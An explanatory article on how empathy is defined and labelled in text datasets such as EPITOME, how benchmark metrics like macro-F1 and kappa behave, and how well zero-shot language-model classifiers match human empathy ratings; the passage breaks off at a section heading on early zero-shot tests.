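# Evaluating AI empathy in text: what zero-shot empathy classification measures

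## What is empathy, and what does it mean to classify it in text?

Empathy classification is a natural language processing task in which a program reads a piece of writing, usually a reply to someone in distress, and labels how much empathy it expresses. Much of the text comes from online peer-support forums, where one person (the seeker) writes about a difficulty and another (the supporter) answers. Researchers have used these programs to study how untrained volunteers write to people in trouble, and to try out automatic feedback for the volunteers. More recently, they have used large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, often giving them only written instructions, and compared the models' labels with people's. Close agreement does not by itself show that a model understands emotion or is fit to offer support.

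### Two replies to one post

Suppose someone writes on a forum, "I finally got the promotion and I've cried every night this week. Dad would have been the first person I rang." One person replies, "I'm so sorry you're hurting. Sending love, and I'm always here if you need to talk." Another writes, "So every time you think about the good news, you remember you can't ring him. What do you think he'd have said?"

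The first reply is warm, but it would fit under almost any unhappy post. The second expresses no sympathy, but its writer has worked out why a promotion would make someone cry, which the post doesn't fully explain. Which reply is more empathetic depends on what empathy means, and psychologists have not settled that. Cuff, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Empathy*, collected 43 distinct definitions and found that they differed on eight points, including whether empathy is a matter of thinking or feeling and whether it must lead to action.

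Most accounts of empathy include at least two components. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels and why, as the second reply does. Affective empathy is feeling something in response to another person's emotion. Stricter definitions require the two feelings to match, so the supporter would have to grieve a little too. The first reply mostly offers concern for the other person's welfare, and researchers disagree about whether such concern is part of empathy. Cuff and colleagues call it sympathy and separate it from empathy because feeling *for* someone differs from feeling *as* they do. Zaki and Ochsner (2016) treat the motivation to help as a third component of empathy.

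Zaki and Ochsner gather a good deal of evidence that the components of empathy do not always occur together, which makes the distinctions between them more important. Autistic people often have difficulty inferring what others think, yet commonly show ordinary distress and concern when they see someone suffer. People with psychopathy tend to show the reverse pattern, and people who report using others for personal gain are better than average at reading other people. So someone can be good at identifying feelings without wishing others well. The chapter also warns against separating the components too sharply, because laboratory studies isolate each one partly by design, and people use both at once in ordinary encounters.

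Researchers in natural language processing have often not defined empathy clearly. Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing*, examined 48 papers in detail and found that 28 gave no definition, left readers to infer one from the task, or gave one too vague to separate empathy from related ideas. The most common evaluation, used in 19 papers, was a single rating that covered only the emotional side of empathy. Such a rating would tend to favour the first reply to the bereaved poster over the second.

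### Felt, expressed and perceived empathy

Empathy can also be looked for in the supporter, in the words, or in the seeker. The psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard described empathy as a sequence of three phases in *The empathy cycle* (1981) and refined the account in *The Phases and Focus of Empathy* (1993). First, the supporter attends closely and experiences something of what the seeker is experiencing (felt empathy). The supporter then conveys that understanding, in words or otherwise (expressed empathy). Finally, the seeker takes it in and feels understood (perceived empathy).

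Each step can fail. A therapist may resonate strongly with a client but say nothing, for fear of interrupting or because the session ends. A client may misunderstand a well-judged remark. Barrett-Lennard therefore expected measures taken at different points in the cycle to agree only loosely. He cites supporting evidence that outside judges' ratings of a therapist's empathy usually correlated weakly with the clients' own ratings, and sometimes not at all.

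Text labels deal with the middle step, expressed empathy. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, state that the empathy they label may differ from what seekers perceive. They did not ask the seekers, because collecting ratings from people in distress is difficult and carries ethical risks. They defend the substitute by citing psychotherapy research that links expressed empathy with good outcomes. This research gives them some support, but the weak correlations above make the defence less convincing, because Barrett-Lennard held that the client's sense of being understood should have the closest tie to outcomes. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, also study empathy in communication rather than as a trait of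 the writer.

The labels also set a looser standard than Barrett-Lennard's second phase. He counted accurately mirroring someone's words as empathy only if a real inner response lay behind it. Observers cannot check for that response from the text alone, so "expressed empathy" in these datasets has to mean whatever they can find in the reply, regardless of what the supporter felt. Researchers can therefore apply the same scale to a volunteer's message and a chatbot's.

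### How a classification benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed test that lets researchers compare systems on the same material. For empathy it has four steps:

1. Researchers collect texts, typically pairs of a seeker's post and one reply.
2. People read a coding manual, which defines each label and gives examples, and then label every pair. EPITOME, the 2020 dataset from Sharma and colleagues, grades three kinds of expressed empathy in this way.
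3. The model receives the same pairs without the labels and predicts a label for each.
4. A program compares the predictions with the human labels, which serve as the answer key, and computes a score.

Systems differ in how much they learn about the task beforehand. A fine-tuned classifier is trained further on labelled examples of the task it is tested on. Sharma and colleagues built theirs this way from a language model called RoBERTa. In few-shot classification, the model gets no such training, but its prompt includes a handful of worked examples. Kumar and colleagues used this method to obtain the ratings they analysed. In zero-shot classification, the prompt contains only written instructions that define the label and give the scale, along with the post and reply to be classified.

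Zero-shot testing takes few resources, and it comes closest to testing whether a general-purpose model can act on a description of empathy. However, "zero-shot" means only that the prompt contains no labelled examples. If a model was trained on much of the public internet, its training data may have included the forum posts, the coding manual or even the labelled dataset. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, advises benchmark builders to test for this kind of leakage, especially where the data are already public.

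Three scores recur in this literature. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the answer key. Macro-F1 is calculated by scoring each label on the balance between missed cases and false alarms, then averaging those scores with equal weight. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance, and its weighted form counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

The choice of metric can change the verdict on a system. Among the older systems that Sharma and colleagues tested for comparison, two reached 73.40 per cent accuracy at judging whether a reply explores the seeker's experience, but their macro-F1 was only 28.22. A program that always answered "no exploration" would get exactly those figures if 73.4 per cent of replies contained none. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.734 × 1 / (0.734 + 1), or about 0.847, for the "no" label and zero for "weak" and "strong", giving an average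 of 0.282. Its kappa would also be zero, because a program that always answers "no" agrees with the human labels only as often as chance predicts.

### What gives a score its meaning

Even a near-perfect score shows only that a model's labels match some people's labels. Whether it also shows anything about empathy depends on the test's construct validity, the extent to which it measures the quality it is said to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) introduced the idea for qualities such as anxiety or rigidity, where no single observable fact can show whether a test is right.

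They saw that the standard used to check a test may be no more accurate than the test itself. In their example, a researcher checks a drawing test for "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings, but the psychiatrist rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because the man straightened a blotter on the desk. The psychiatrist's rating is also a fallible measure of the trait. Trained annotators' labels are likewise measurements of empathy, and they need validating too.

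Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, added that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test itself, so the same scores can support one interpretation but not another. He named two problems that can make an interpretation wrong, and most tests have some of both. A test can be too narrow and leave out part of the quality it is meant to measure, as an empathy scale that counted only warm phrases would. Its scores can also reflect something irrelevant, such as surface clues that allow a correct answer without the ability being tested.

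Some of the evidence about what a benchmark measures concerns its labels. They should cover the whole concept of empathy, so that the benchmark does not measure only warmth. Raters should also agree on the labels, since a label that depends on who applies it is a poor basis for a score. Agreement is not sufficient, however, because raters who share a mistaken rule can agree perfectly.

How test-takers arrive at their answers also matters. Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching people take a test, and one of their cautionary cases concerns empathy. Psychologists measured it by having a judge observe someone briefly and then predict that person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how the judge perceived people in general. A judge could score well without picking up anything about the individual, so the scores were not evidence of skill at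 reading particular people. The same worry applies to a model that knows what supportive replies usually look like.

If the labels capture empathy, they should correlate with other good measures of it, including seekers' own reports of feeling understood, and perhaps with what happens to those seekers later. They should not correlate too closely with unrelated features, such as the length of a reply. Cronbach and Meehl called the set of expected relations around a quality its nomological network, and held that a quality has only as much meaning as its network gives it. The network for empathy in short forum replies is still sparse.

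The last kind of evidence concerns use. Shepard (2016), writing on educational assessment, argues that validation should address a test's particular intended purpose. Messick asked for specific proof that a test is relevant and useful in each applied setting, and for attention to consequences. Sharma and colleagues ran their classifier over 235,000 forum interactions and concluded that most supporters do not become more empathetic with practice. An imperfect classifier can be adequate for studying averages on that scale if its errors do not drift over time, but the same error rate could be unacceptable in a system that selects which replies a suicidal person sees.

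Benchmark builders rarely gather much of this evidence. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, checking how the phenomenon each one names connects to its task, its metric and its makers' claims. Among the benchmarks that defined their phenomenon, 47.8 per cent used a contested definition. Only 53.4 per cent of all the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. In their worked example, the reviewers judge the GSM8K problem set to be a generally valid test of school mathematics, but ask for more clarity where people treat its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

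### What a high score might support

Claims about empathy scores can stretch in the same way. From the weakest to the strongest, a high score might be taken to show that:

1. the model can apply a coding manual to the kind of text in the test;
2. it recognises supportive language more generally;
3. it understands what a person feels and why;
4. it can respond well to that person;
5. it is fit for therapeutic work.

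A well-made benchmark supports the first claim almost by construction, provided the human labels are consistent and the model has not seen them before. Supporting the second requires the result to hold on other forums, under other manuals and with other raters. The third claim is about how the model reaches its answers. Matching labels alone cannot establish it, for the same reason the questionnaire tests of the 1950s failed, and it also depends on how one defines understanding.

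The fourth claim changes the task from judging replies to writing them. Many people can tell a good novel from a bad one without being able to write one, and a model might write consoling replies but label other people's replies badly. The list therefore ranks claims by how much they assert beyond the test result, and a model could satisfy a later claim while failing an earlier one.

Fitness for therapeutic work requires the most. A therapist has to notice danger, keep track of a person over weeks or months, disagree when agreement would do harm, and know when to refer someone elsewhere. A label on one reply to one post doesn't measure any of these abilities.

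## How do datasets turn empathy into labels, and do they label the same thing?

A model's score on an empathy benchmark depends on what the labellers counted as empathy. EPITOME is a good starting point because Sharma and colleagues published both their definitions and the questions they asked annotators. Other datasets use "empathy" for quite different things, including how people say they feel after reading the news. A model that has learned one set of labels may therefore have learned little about the others.

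### How EPITOME grades a reply

Many established empathy scales are designed for long, in-person conversations, where a therapist's tone of voice counts. Sharma and colleagues worked with clinical psychologists to adapt such scales to short written replies. Annotators grade each reply as none, weak or strong (0, 1 or 2) on three scales. Emotional Reactions covers expressions of warmth, compassion or concern. Interpretations covers showing an understanding of the seeker's feelings and experiences. Explorations covers attempts to learn about feelings and experiences that the seeker's post doesn't mention.

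The paper illustrates the grades with replies to a single post, "I am about to have an anxiety attack":

| Scale | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional Reactions | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying", or an account of the supporter's own anxiety attacks |
| Explorations | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

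Strong replies are more specific than weak ones. "Everything will be fine" hints at concern, while "I feel really sad for you" names the supporter's feeling. Anyone can write "I understand how you feel" without having understood anything, but "This must be terrifying" makes a specific guess about what the other person feels. "What happened?" is weak because it would fit under almost any post. A reply gets zero on all three scales if it only gives advice ("Try talking to friends"), only states a fact, or is abusive.

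Separate scales help with cases like the two replies to the bereaved poster who had been promoted. "I'm so sorry you're hurting" would probably get a strong grade for Emotional Reactions and little else. The reply about not being able to ring him would get nothing for Emotional Reactions, but strong grades for Interpretations and probably Explorations. With a single rating, annotators would have had to decide which kind of empathy matters more.

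Annotators cannot check whether an interpretation is right, so a plausible wrong guess gets the same grade as a correct one. For example, a reply might guess that someone on the edge of an anxiety attack is terrified when they feel ashamed or exhausted.

Sharma and colleagues also add the grades into a total out of six when they analyse behaviour on the forum, so a specific question counts as much as an open expression of sorrow. The total is convenient, but nothing in the definitions justifies adding the grades together.

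### Eight annotators and 10,143 replies

The replies came from TalkLife, a large peer-support network, and from 55 mental-health communities on Reddit. Sharma and colleagues hired eight crowdworkers through a freelancing site and trained them more carefully than is usual for crowdwork. The workers went through ten examples with prepared feedback, discussed the instructions by phone, and labelled 20 trial pairs that the researchers checked by hand. The researchers dropped two workers at that stage and kept spot-checking the others.

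Annotators also highlighted the words that justified each grade, which the paper calls rationales. In "That must be terrible! I'm here for you", "That must be terrible" is the rationale for a strong Interpretation. Researchers can use rationales to check whether a model picks out the same evidence as people.

In EPITOME, agreement between pairs of annotators averaged a kappa of 0.6865, and each pair had labelled more than 50 posts in common. Earlier work on face-to-face therapy had reported about 0.60. EPITOME's figure is respectable, but a single average can't show whether all three scales are equally reliable. Experts have since re-rated some of the replies.

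Labelling expressed empathy avoided the ethical risks of questioning seekers. It also suited the researchers' material, millions of archived posts, because a trained reader can grade a reply long after the seeker has left the forum.

The grades turned out to be very uneven:

| Scale | Source | None | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional Reactions | TalkLife | 3,656 | 2,945 | 461 |
| Emotional Reactions | Reddit | 2,034 | 899 | 148 |
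| Interpretations | TalkLife | 5,533 | 178 | 1,351 |
| Interpretations | Reddit | 1,645 | 115 | 1,321 |
| Explorations | TalkLife | 5,137 | 767 | 1,158 |
| Explorations | Reddit | 2,600 | 104 | 377 |

Only 178 of the 7,062 TalkLife replies, or 2.5 per cent, contain a weak Interpretation. When TalkLife supporters expressed an interpretation, it was usually strong, whereas their emotional reactions were usually weak. The wording of the task may partly explain this. For Emotional Reactions and Explorations, annotators chose directly among three levels. For Interpretations, they answered yes or no, then ticked whether the reply showed understanding by speculating about the seeker's feelings, paraphrasing them, or bringing in similar experiences. Most of those options fit the definition of a strong Interpretation, so "weak" is a narrow category for bare claims of understanding.

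The imbalance affects scores because macro-F1 gives the three grades equal weight. Weak Interpretations make up 2.69 per cent of the TalkLife test set, or about 38 replies, but performance on that grade counts for a third of a model's score on this scale. Classifying four more of them correctly would raise recall for the grade by about ten percentage points. Strong Interpretations appear in 43 per cent of the Reddit replies and 19 per cent of the TalkLife ones, so a model's scores on the two sources may also differ even if its ability is the same.

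### Whose empathy, and who says so?

Unlike EPITOME, EmpatheticDialogues labels the speaker's emotion. For *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) asked 810 US crowdworkers to choose an emotion word, describe a time they had felt that way, and then chat about it with another worker. The listener saw neither the word nor the description. This produced 24,850 short conversations, each labeled with one of 32 emotions.

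In a conversation labelled "afraid", the speaker mentions strange noises at night and the listener answers, "oh no! That's scary!" The label would still be "afraid" if the listener had been rude, because the speaker chose it before the conversation began. A model that predicts these labels well is good at recognising emotions. Rashkin and colleagues also asked people to judge how empathetic their models' replies were, but those judgements are separate from the dataset's labels.

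In *Modeling Empathy and Distress in Reaction to News Stories*, Buechel, Buffone and colleagues (2018) argued that a third party's rating is only a weak form of ground truth, and had writers rate themselves. Their 403 participants each read five news stories likely to evoke empathy. After each story, they rated how strongly they felt six states such as "warm", "tender" and "moved", which give a score for empathic concern, and eight such as "troubled" and "alarmed", which give a score for personal distress. They then wrote about the story as they would to friends.

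The final dataset has 1,860 messages. Concern and distress correlated at 0.451, which supports treating them as related but distinct. The ratings were also internally consistent. When the researchers randomly split each scale's items in half, the halves correlated at 0.875 for concern and 0.924 for distress, which is good evidence that the scales measure something stable.

Whether the questionnaire measures empathy depends on the definition, since Cuff and colleagues would call warm concern for a sufferer sympathy. Lahnala and colleagues argue in their 2022 review that a reader can feel moved or upset for reasons unrelated to taking the sufferer's perspective. Psychologists who use this questionnaire often instruct participants to imagine how the other person feels. The messages also don't answer anyone seeking support, and the people in the news stories never read them, so a high score describes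 the writer's state, not support that anyone received.

Other datasets use outside readers but ask them different questions. *Condolence and Empathy in Online Communities* (Zhou and Jurgens, 2020) defines empathy as appraising a situation as the distressed person does. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2025), which reused the data, reports that two trained annotators considered six aspects of the situation, including its pleasantness, the person's control over it and who is responsible. They then gave each Reddit condolence a single rating from 1 to 5.

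Responsibility is awkward to include in an empathy label. If supporters get higher ratings for agreeing with the seeker about who or what is at fault, the label partly measures endorsement of the seeker's account. A supporter can acknowledge that someone feels betrayed without agreeing that a betrayal took place.

Motivational interviewing is a counselling style for helping people change their behaviour, and its codes describe what a counsellor does. Experts applied 14 such codes to sentences in Reddit replies. Nine fit the style, including affirming, asking open questions and reflecting back what the client means. The other five, such as confronting, warning and advising without permission, do not. Reflections come closest to empathy. Lahnala and colleagues give a textbook example in which a patient says that chest pain is frightening, and the counsellor answers, "It reminds you of your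 heart attack." EPITOME's annotators would probably grade that as a strong Interpretation.

*It Takes Two to Empathize* (Hosseini and Caragea, 2021) presents IEmpathize, a dataset in which some labels describe the person asking for support. Two graduate students read 5,007 sentences from a cancer forum and judged whether the writer seemed to be seeking empathy (1,046), providing it (966) or doing neither (2,995). The labels don't grade the quality of the empathy, so "you in my prayers" and a perceptive account of someone's fear can both count as providing it.

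*Empathic Conversations* (Omitaomu, Tafreshi and colleagues, 2022) provides several kinds of label for the same material. Pairs of crowdworkers discussed distressing news stories by text, and the dataset includes ratings from the speakers, their partners and outside readers.

| Dataset | Who assigns the label | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| EPITOME | Trained crowdworkers | Three kinds of empathy expressed in a reply |
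| EmpatheticDialogues | The speaker, before the conversation | The speaker's emotion |
| News reactions | The writer | The writer's own concern and distress |
| Condolence data | Two trained annotators | How far a reply shares the distressed person's appraisal |
| Motivational-interviewing codes | Experts | What a supporter does in a sentence |
| IEmpathize | Two graduate students | Whether a sentence seeks or provides empathy |
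| Empathic Conversations | The speaker, the partner and outside readers | Empathy for people in a news story |

Because of these differences, the same reply can rate well under one scheme and poorly under another. Suppose a supporter answers the anxious poster by describing their own anxiety attacks. Under EPITOME's definitions, that is a strong Interpretation, but self-disclosure is one of the five motivational-interviewing codes that depart from the counselling style. A reply that only gives information scores zero in EPITOME but counts as good practice in the interviewing codes. Advice alone also scores zero in EPITOME, but a later set of labels for EmpatheticDialogues includes "suggesting" among nine empathic intents.

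The interviewing codes measure how closely a counsellor follows a method, so a response that departs from it may still be empathetic. But the contrast probably arises because counsellors and peers are expected to respond differently. A counsellor's own anxiety can distract from the client's, while a peer on a forum may be welcome because they have been through the same thing. Training or prompting a model with either scheme builds those expectations into its labels.

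### Three ratings of the same conversation

Omitaomu and colleagues test most directly whether these perspectives agree. Before each of 500 conversations, both participants read a news story and rated their own concern and distress. Afterwards, each rated their partner's empathy from 1 to 7. Three other workers then rated the individual turns.

For the person who opened the conversation, self-reported empathy correlated at only 0.125 with the empathy their partner perceived, compared with 0.35 for the other person. Outside readers' ratings of the turns correlated at 0.13 with the partner's rating and did not correlate significantly with the speaker's own. A count of pronouns correlated more strongly with perceived empathy than any of these measures, at 0.468. The researchers connect this with people relating the story to their own lives.

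Some of the disagreement is noise. Outside readers' agreement on empathy was only 0.274 by Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected statistic similar to kappa, and was the lowest of the four qualities they rated. Filtering out discrepant ratings and averaging differently raises alpha above 0.7 for every label, but the researchers describe this as common "alpha hacking" and leave the choice to users of the data. Partners' ratings also clustered near the top of the scale, which tends to shrink correlations, and participants gave their self-reports before the conversation started.

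The underlying relations are therefore probably stronger than 0.13 suggests. But they need not be strong, and Barrett-Lennard expected a loose fit. In practice, researchers who substitute one label for another work with the noisy ratings.

Some of these labels are also much harder for models to predict. Giorgi, Sedoc and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of WASSA 2024 Shared Task on Empathy and Personality Detection*, report a competition on this dataset, extended with conversations between people and chatbots. The best team's predictions correlated at 0.582 with outside readers' ratings of turns and 0.523 with writers' self-reported concern. The organisers' fine-tuned models did better on both, at 0.694 and 0.629. The best result for empathy as the conversational partner perceived it was 0.193, and no team's correlation was statistically significant.

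Only four teams attempted that last task, and the test set had 67 conversations, so the results don't prove that perceived empathy is unpredictable. The ordering is still plausible, because outside readers judge the text, which is also the model's input. A conversation partner brings their own mood, history and hopes for the conversation, most of which aren't in the text.

### A loosely defined word

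Empathy has many meanings, so papers need to specify which one they use. More than half of those in the 2022 review by Lahnala and colleagues did not. Of the other 20, three linked particular behaviours to empathy without defining it, and 17 grounded their definition in theory. Nine of those 17 did so briefly and eight, including EPITOME, did so thoroughly.

Only eight papers in the review labelled several aspects of empathy and covered both its cognitive and emotional sides. Others defined empathy as having several parts but then asked people for a single rating of emotional warmth or understanding. The review argues that this weakens construct validity and makes results hard to compare, because two papers can report "empathy" scores for different qualities.

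Lahnala and colleagues recommend narrower terms, such as sympathy (sorrow for someone's present suffering), tenderness (a warm response to vulnerability) and compassion (a broader feeling that includes a wish to protect or care for the person). They also suggest measuring empathic accuracy by comparing what an observer infers with what the other person reports having thought and felt. As far as they knew, no one in natural language processing had done this. Measuring accuracy would address the gap in EPITOME, where nobody knows whether "This must be terrifying" correctly described the person's feelings.

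Datasets that define empathy vaguely can still have compatible labels. People who would struggle to define "tall" still mostly agree about who is tall. If the same holds for empathy, training a model on one dataset should help it predict the labels in another.

### Training on one label and testing on another

Lahnala and colleagues (2025) tested this with 18 prediction tasks from nine datasets. The tasks covered every dataset in the table above except IEmpathize, plus two later sets of labels for EmpatheticDialogues and a collection of supportive tweets from India and Pakistan. EPITOME supplied three tasks, one for each scale, from its Reddit replies only.

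Two of the researchers first rated every task from 1 to 5 on how detailed its definition of empathy was, how directly its labels corresponded to that definition (the "link"), and how strongly its setting would lead one to expect empathy. Their agreement was high for definition (alpha 0.86) and link (0.83) but much lower for setting (0.46). They rated definition and link separately because the two can differ. The Condolence data, for example, got 5 for definition but 2 for link, because annotators condensed six aspects of a situation into one number. Each EPITOME scale got 3 on both.

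The team also sorted the tasks into three groups of six. "Direct" tasks predict specific parts of empathy, "abstract" tasks compress it into broader labels, and "adjacent" tasks predict something related, such as emotion. The team put EPITOME's scales in the abstract group.

All the models started from RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019. The researchers froze it and trained only adapters, which are small extra layers inserted into the network. For each pair of tasks, they trained an adapter on the first task, stacked a new one on top, and continued training on the second task's data. They compared the result with a model trained on the second task alone. They tried each of the 18 tasks as preparation for the other 17, for a total of 306 combinations.

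Preparation rarely produced statistically significant gains and far more often produced significant losses. Preparation on direct tasks gave the most gains and did the least damage, but no preparation significantly improved any abstract task. The following pairs show the range of results. Scores are F1, except for condolence empathy, where they are correlations with the human ratings.

| First task | Second task | Second task alone | After the first task |
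|---|---|---|---|
| EPITOME Emotional Reactions | EPITOME Interpretations | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| EPITOME Explorations | EPITOME Interpretations | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Speaker's emotion (EmpatheticDialogues) | EPITOME Interpretations | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Writer's distress (news reactions) | EPITOME Explorations | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Turn-level empathy (Empathic Conversations) | Condolence empathy | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Speaker's emotion (EmpatheticDialogues) | Condolence empathy | 0.43 | 0.26 |
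| Condolence empathy | Fit with motivational interviewing | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| EPITOME Explorations | Speaker's emotion (EmpatheticDialogues) | 0.39 | 0.04 |

Lahnala and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted the percentage gain or loss for each pair, then shuffled one feature at a time to see how much the predictions depended on it. Shuffling the difference in definition ratings lowered the regression's R², the share of variation it explained, by 0.399. The drop was 0.292 for the link ratings and 0.228 for whether the texts came from the same kind of source. General measures of similarity between datasets, which earlier research had found useful for predicting transfer, made almost no difference.

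The researchers conclude that the field needs precise definitions with several dimensions, and labels that correspond directly to them. This is sensible, but the regression supports it less than the figures suggest, because all 306 pairs reuse the same 18 tasks. A rating may therefore partly identify a particular dataset. For instance, the Condolence data's unusual combination of 5 and 2 could stand in for anything else that sets that dataset apart.

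The grouping is also open to question. The paper classes EPITOME's three separate scales as abstract partly because outside readers assigned the scores, yet it classes turn-level empathy in Empathic Conversations as direct, even though that is a single score also given by outside readers. The paper acknowledges that the groups took several hours of discussion to settle and would be hard to reproduce.

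A second experiment was closer to how people might use transfer in practice. The researchers halved the training data for the second task and tested whether training on another task first could make up for the loss. Direct tasks were somewhat better preparation for abstract ones, but the three groups otherwise did about equally well, and the researchers found no substantial evidence that direct tasks are more useful when data are scarce.

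### Does failed transfer mean there is no common concept?

Failed transfer does not show that these datasets measure unrelated concepts, because distinct parts of a single concept can also fail to transfer. In EPITOME, preparing a model on Emotional Reactions or Explorations lowered its score on Interpretations from 0.63 to 0.56, although all three scales come from the same annotators, manual and replies. EPITOME's designers separated the scales because expressing concern, showing understanding and asking questions are different things to do.

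Some of the losses look like failures of training. An F1 of 0.04 on EmpatheticDialogues means the model could barely tell the 32 emotions apart, whereas it scored between 0.36 and 0.39 after every other preparation. The adapters probably settled on a poor solution in that run. A conflict between two ideas of empathy seems an unlikely cause, especially since the model still scored 0.38 after preparation on EPITOME's other two scales.

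Other tasks had little room to improve. The model trained only on news reactions already predicted writers' concern with a correlation of 0.92, and with preparation the correlation ranged from 0.90 to 0.94. This baseline is surprisingly high, since Giorgi and colleagues list 0.545 as the best average for concern and distress in the 2021 competition, which used closely related data. A different split between training and test sets may explain the gap. Preparation also tends to help most when a model has few examples of the new task, and in the main experiment the model had all the available examples.

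The choice of model also matters. RoBERTa-base is tiny by current standards, and each adapter learned from labels alone, without a definition. An adapter could easily learn to associate question marks with Explorations, which would help on that scale but not with condolences. A larger model might start with a more general representation of supportive language. Even successful transfer would not have proved that two datasets share a concept, because the same surface cue, such as "I'm so sorry", might predict the labels in both.

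A better test of the concept would use human annotators instead of models. They could label the same replies under EPITOME, the appraisal definition and the motivational-interviewing codes, and researchers could then check which labels correlate. The work by Omitaomu and colleagues comes closest, but it compares raters more than coding manuals.

The 2025 results weaken the case for treating a score on one dataset as a score for empathy in general. A classifier that reproduces EPITOME's grades may be no better at judging condolences or counselling than one that doesn't. In zero-shot classification, the prompt supplies the definition of empathy, so one large model could in principle follow EPITOME's manual for one reply and a counselling manual for the next. Results from adapters trained only on labels can't show whether it would succeed. To find out, researchers would need to prompt the model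 with each manual and compare its labels with those of people who used the same manual.

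## How does zero-shot empathy classification work, and how well do models score?

A zero-shot classifier gets a description of the labels in its prompt but no labeled examples. Early results on EPITOME were poor. In a 2024 test, GPT-4 was less accurate than a program that always answers "none" would have been. Newer models agree with trained student raters roughly as well as the students agree with one another, at least on therapy transcripts. It is hard to say exactly how much the models have improved, because the later studies also changed the texts and the metrics.

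### One reply, from prompt to score

*Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (Chen, Swartz and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt that could be used to grade the second reply to the bereaved poster, "So every time you think about the good news, you remember you can't ring him. What do you think he'd have said?" The prompt tells the model to act as a professional evaluator of therapists' empathy, then gives shortened versions of EPITOME's three scales and the criteria for grades 0, 1 and 2. The post and reply come next. Finally, the prompt asks for an explanation of up to 70 words that cites phrases from the reply, and a grade on each scale.

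A model's output might include an explanation that the reply links the good news to the father's absence and asks a specific question, followed by scores of 0 for Emotional Reactions, 2 for Interpretations and 2 for Explorations. A short program finds each scale's name in the output and reads the number after it. Suppose the human annotators gave 0, 2 and 1, because they found the question too open for a strong Exploration. The program records two matches and one error. That error lowers the F1 scores of two grades in macro-F1, because it counts as a missed "weak" and an incorrect "strong". Weighted kappa would penalise it less than confusing a 0 with a 2.

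A model may hedge between two grades or decline to answer, so researchers have to decide how to score such answers. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) counted every answer that didn't name exactly one label as an error. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna gave nine such answers in 50,532 requests. Dropping invalid answers instead would raise the score of a model that declined the difficult cases. Refusals could be more common on EPITOME than on ordinary social media, since some EPITOME posts concern suicide and self-harm.

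*Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Empathetic Dialogue Responses* (Xu and Jiang, 2024) used a simpler prompt. The model rates one scale at a time as "strong", "weak" or "no communication", and doesn't have to explain its rating. The prompt's definitions also include EPITOME's sample phrases, such as "Everything will be fine" for a weak Emotional Reaction. These graded phrases are very nearly labelled examples, so the line between zero-shot and few-shot prompting is less sharp than the terms suggest.

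Labelled data can also influence zero-shot results through the choice of prompt. Xu and Jiang wrote three sets of prompts and kept the one that did best on 100 labelled items. Chen and colleagues revised theirs by checking variants against EPITOME's Reddit labels. Neither team trained a model for these tests, but a practitioner with no labelled data couldn't choose prompts this way and should probably expect slightly lower scores.

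### What always answering "none" would score

A score means little unless you know what a program could get by ignoring the text. On Emotional Reactions, 2,034 of EPITOME's 3,081 Reddit replies are graded "none", so a program that always answers "none" would be 66.0 per cent accurate.

Its macro-F1 is much lower. For the "none" grade, precision (the share of its "none" answers that are right) is 0.660, and recall (the share of true "none" replies that it finds) is 1. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum:

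2 × 0.660 × 1 / (0.660 + 1) = 0.795

The program never labels a reply weak or strong, so its F1 is zero for both. Its macro-F1 is the average of 0.795, 0 and 0, which is 0.265. The same program would get 53.4 per cent accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.232 on Interpretations, and 84.4 per cent and 0.305 on Explorations. An accuracy of 80 per cent would therefore be respectable on Interpretations but lower than this program's on Explorations.

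Macro-F1 exposes this kind of program, but it can also make a good classifier look mediocre. A classifier that recognised every "none" and every "weak" Emotional Reaction on Reddit, but graded all 148 strong ones as weak, would be right 95.2 per cent of the time. Its F1 scores would be 1 for "none", 0.924 for "weak" and zero for "strong", which average to a macro-F1 of 0.641.

Real classifiers also struggle with weak Interpretations, which make up only 115 of the Reddit replies. When Xu and Jiang retrained the EPITOME classifier, it scored an F1 of 0.861 for "none" and 0.842 for "strong" but never correctly identified a weak Interpretation. Its accuracy was 83.4 per cent and its macro-F1 was 0.567. Flan-T5-XL, a larger fine-tuned model, had a recall of 0.211 for the weak grade, which corresponds to 4 out of 19 replies. Those four contributed about 0.07 to its macro-F1 of 0.662.

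The original results also rank two models differently depending on the metric, probably for the same reason. On Reddit Interpretations, the classifier that Sharma and colleagues built was more accurate than DialoGPT, an older conversational model they had fine-tuned for comparison (84.0 against 81.9 per cent). But DialoGPT had the higher macro-F1 (0.690 against 0.626).

The weak grade is rare, but one of the main reasons to have an Interpretations scale is to distinguish bare claims of understanding from specific ones. Jisun (2026), in *Detection != Reliable Control*, retrained the EPITOME classifier on the Reddit data and found that it never predicted the weak grade for any of the 617 test replies. In effect, it only detected whether an interpretation was present. It also could not reliably distinguish between the replies in 16 pairs that were matched for warmth and differed only in how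 specific their understanding was.

### Early zero-shot tests

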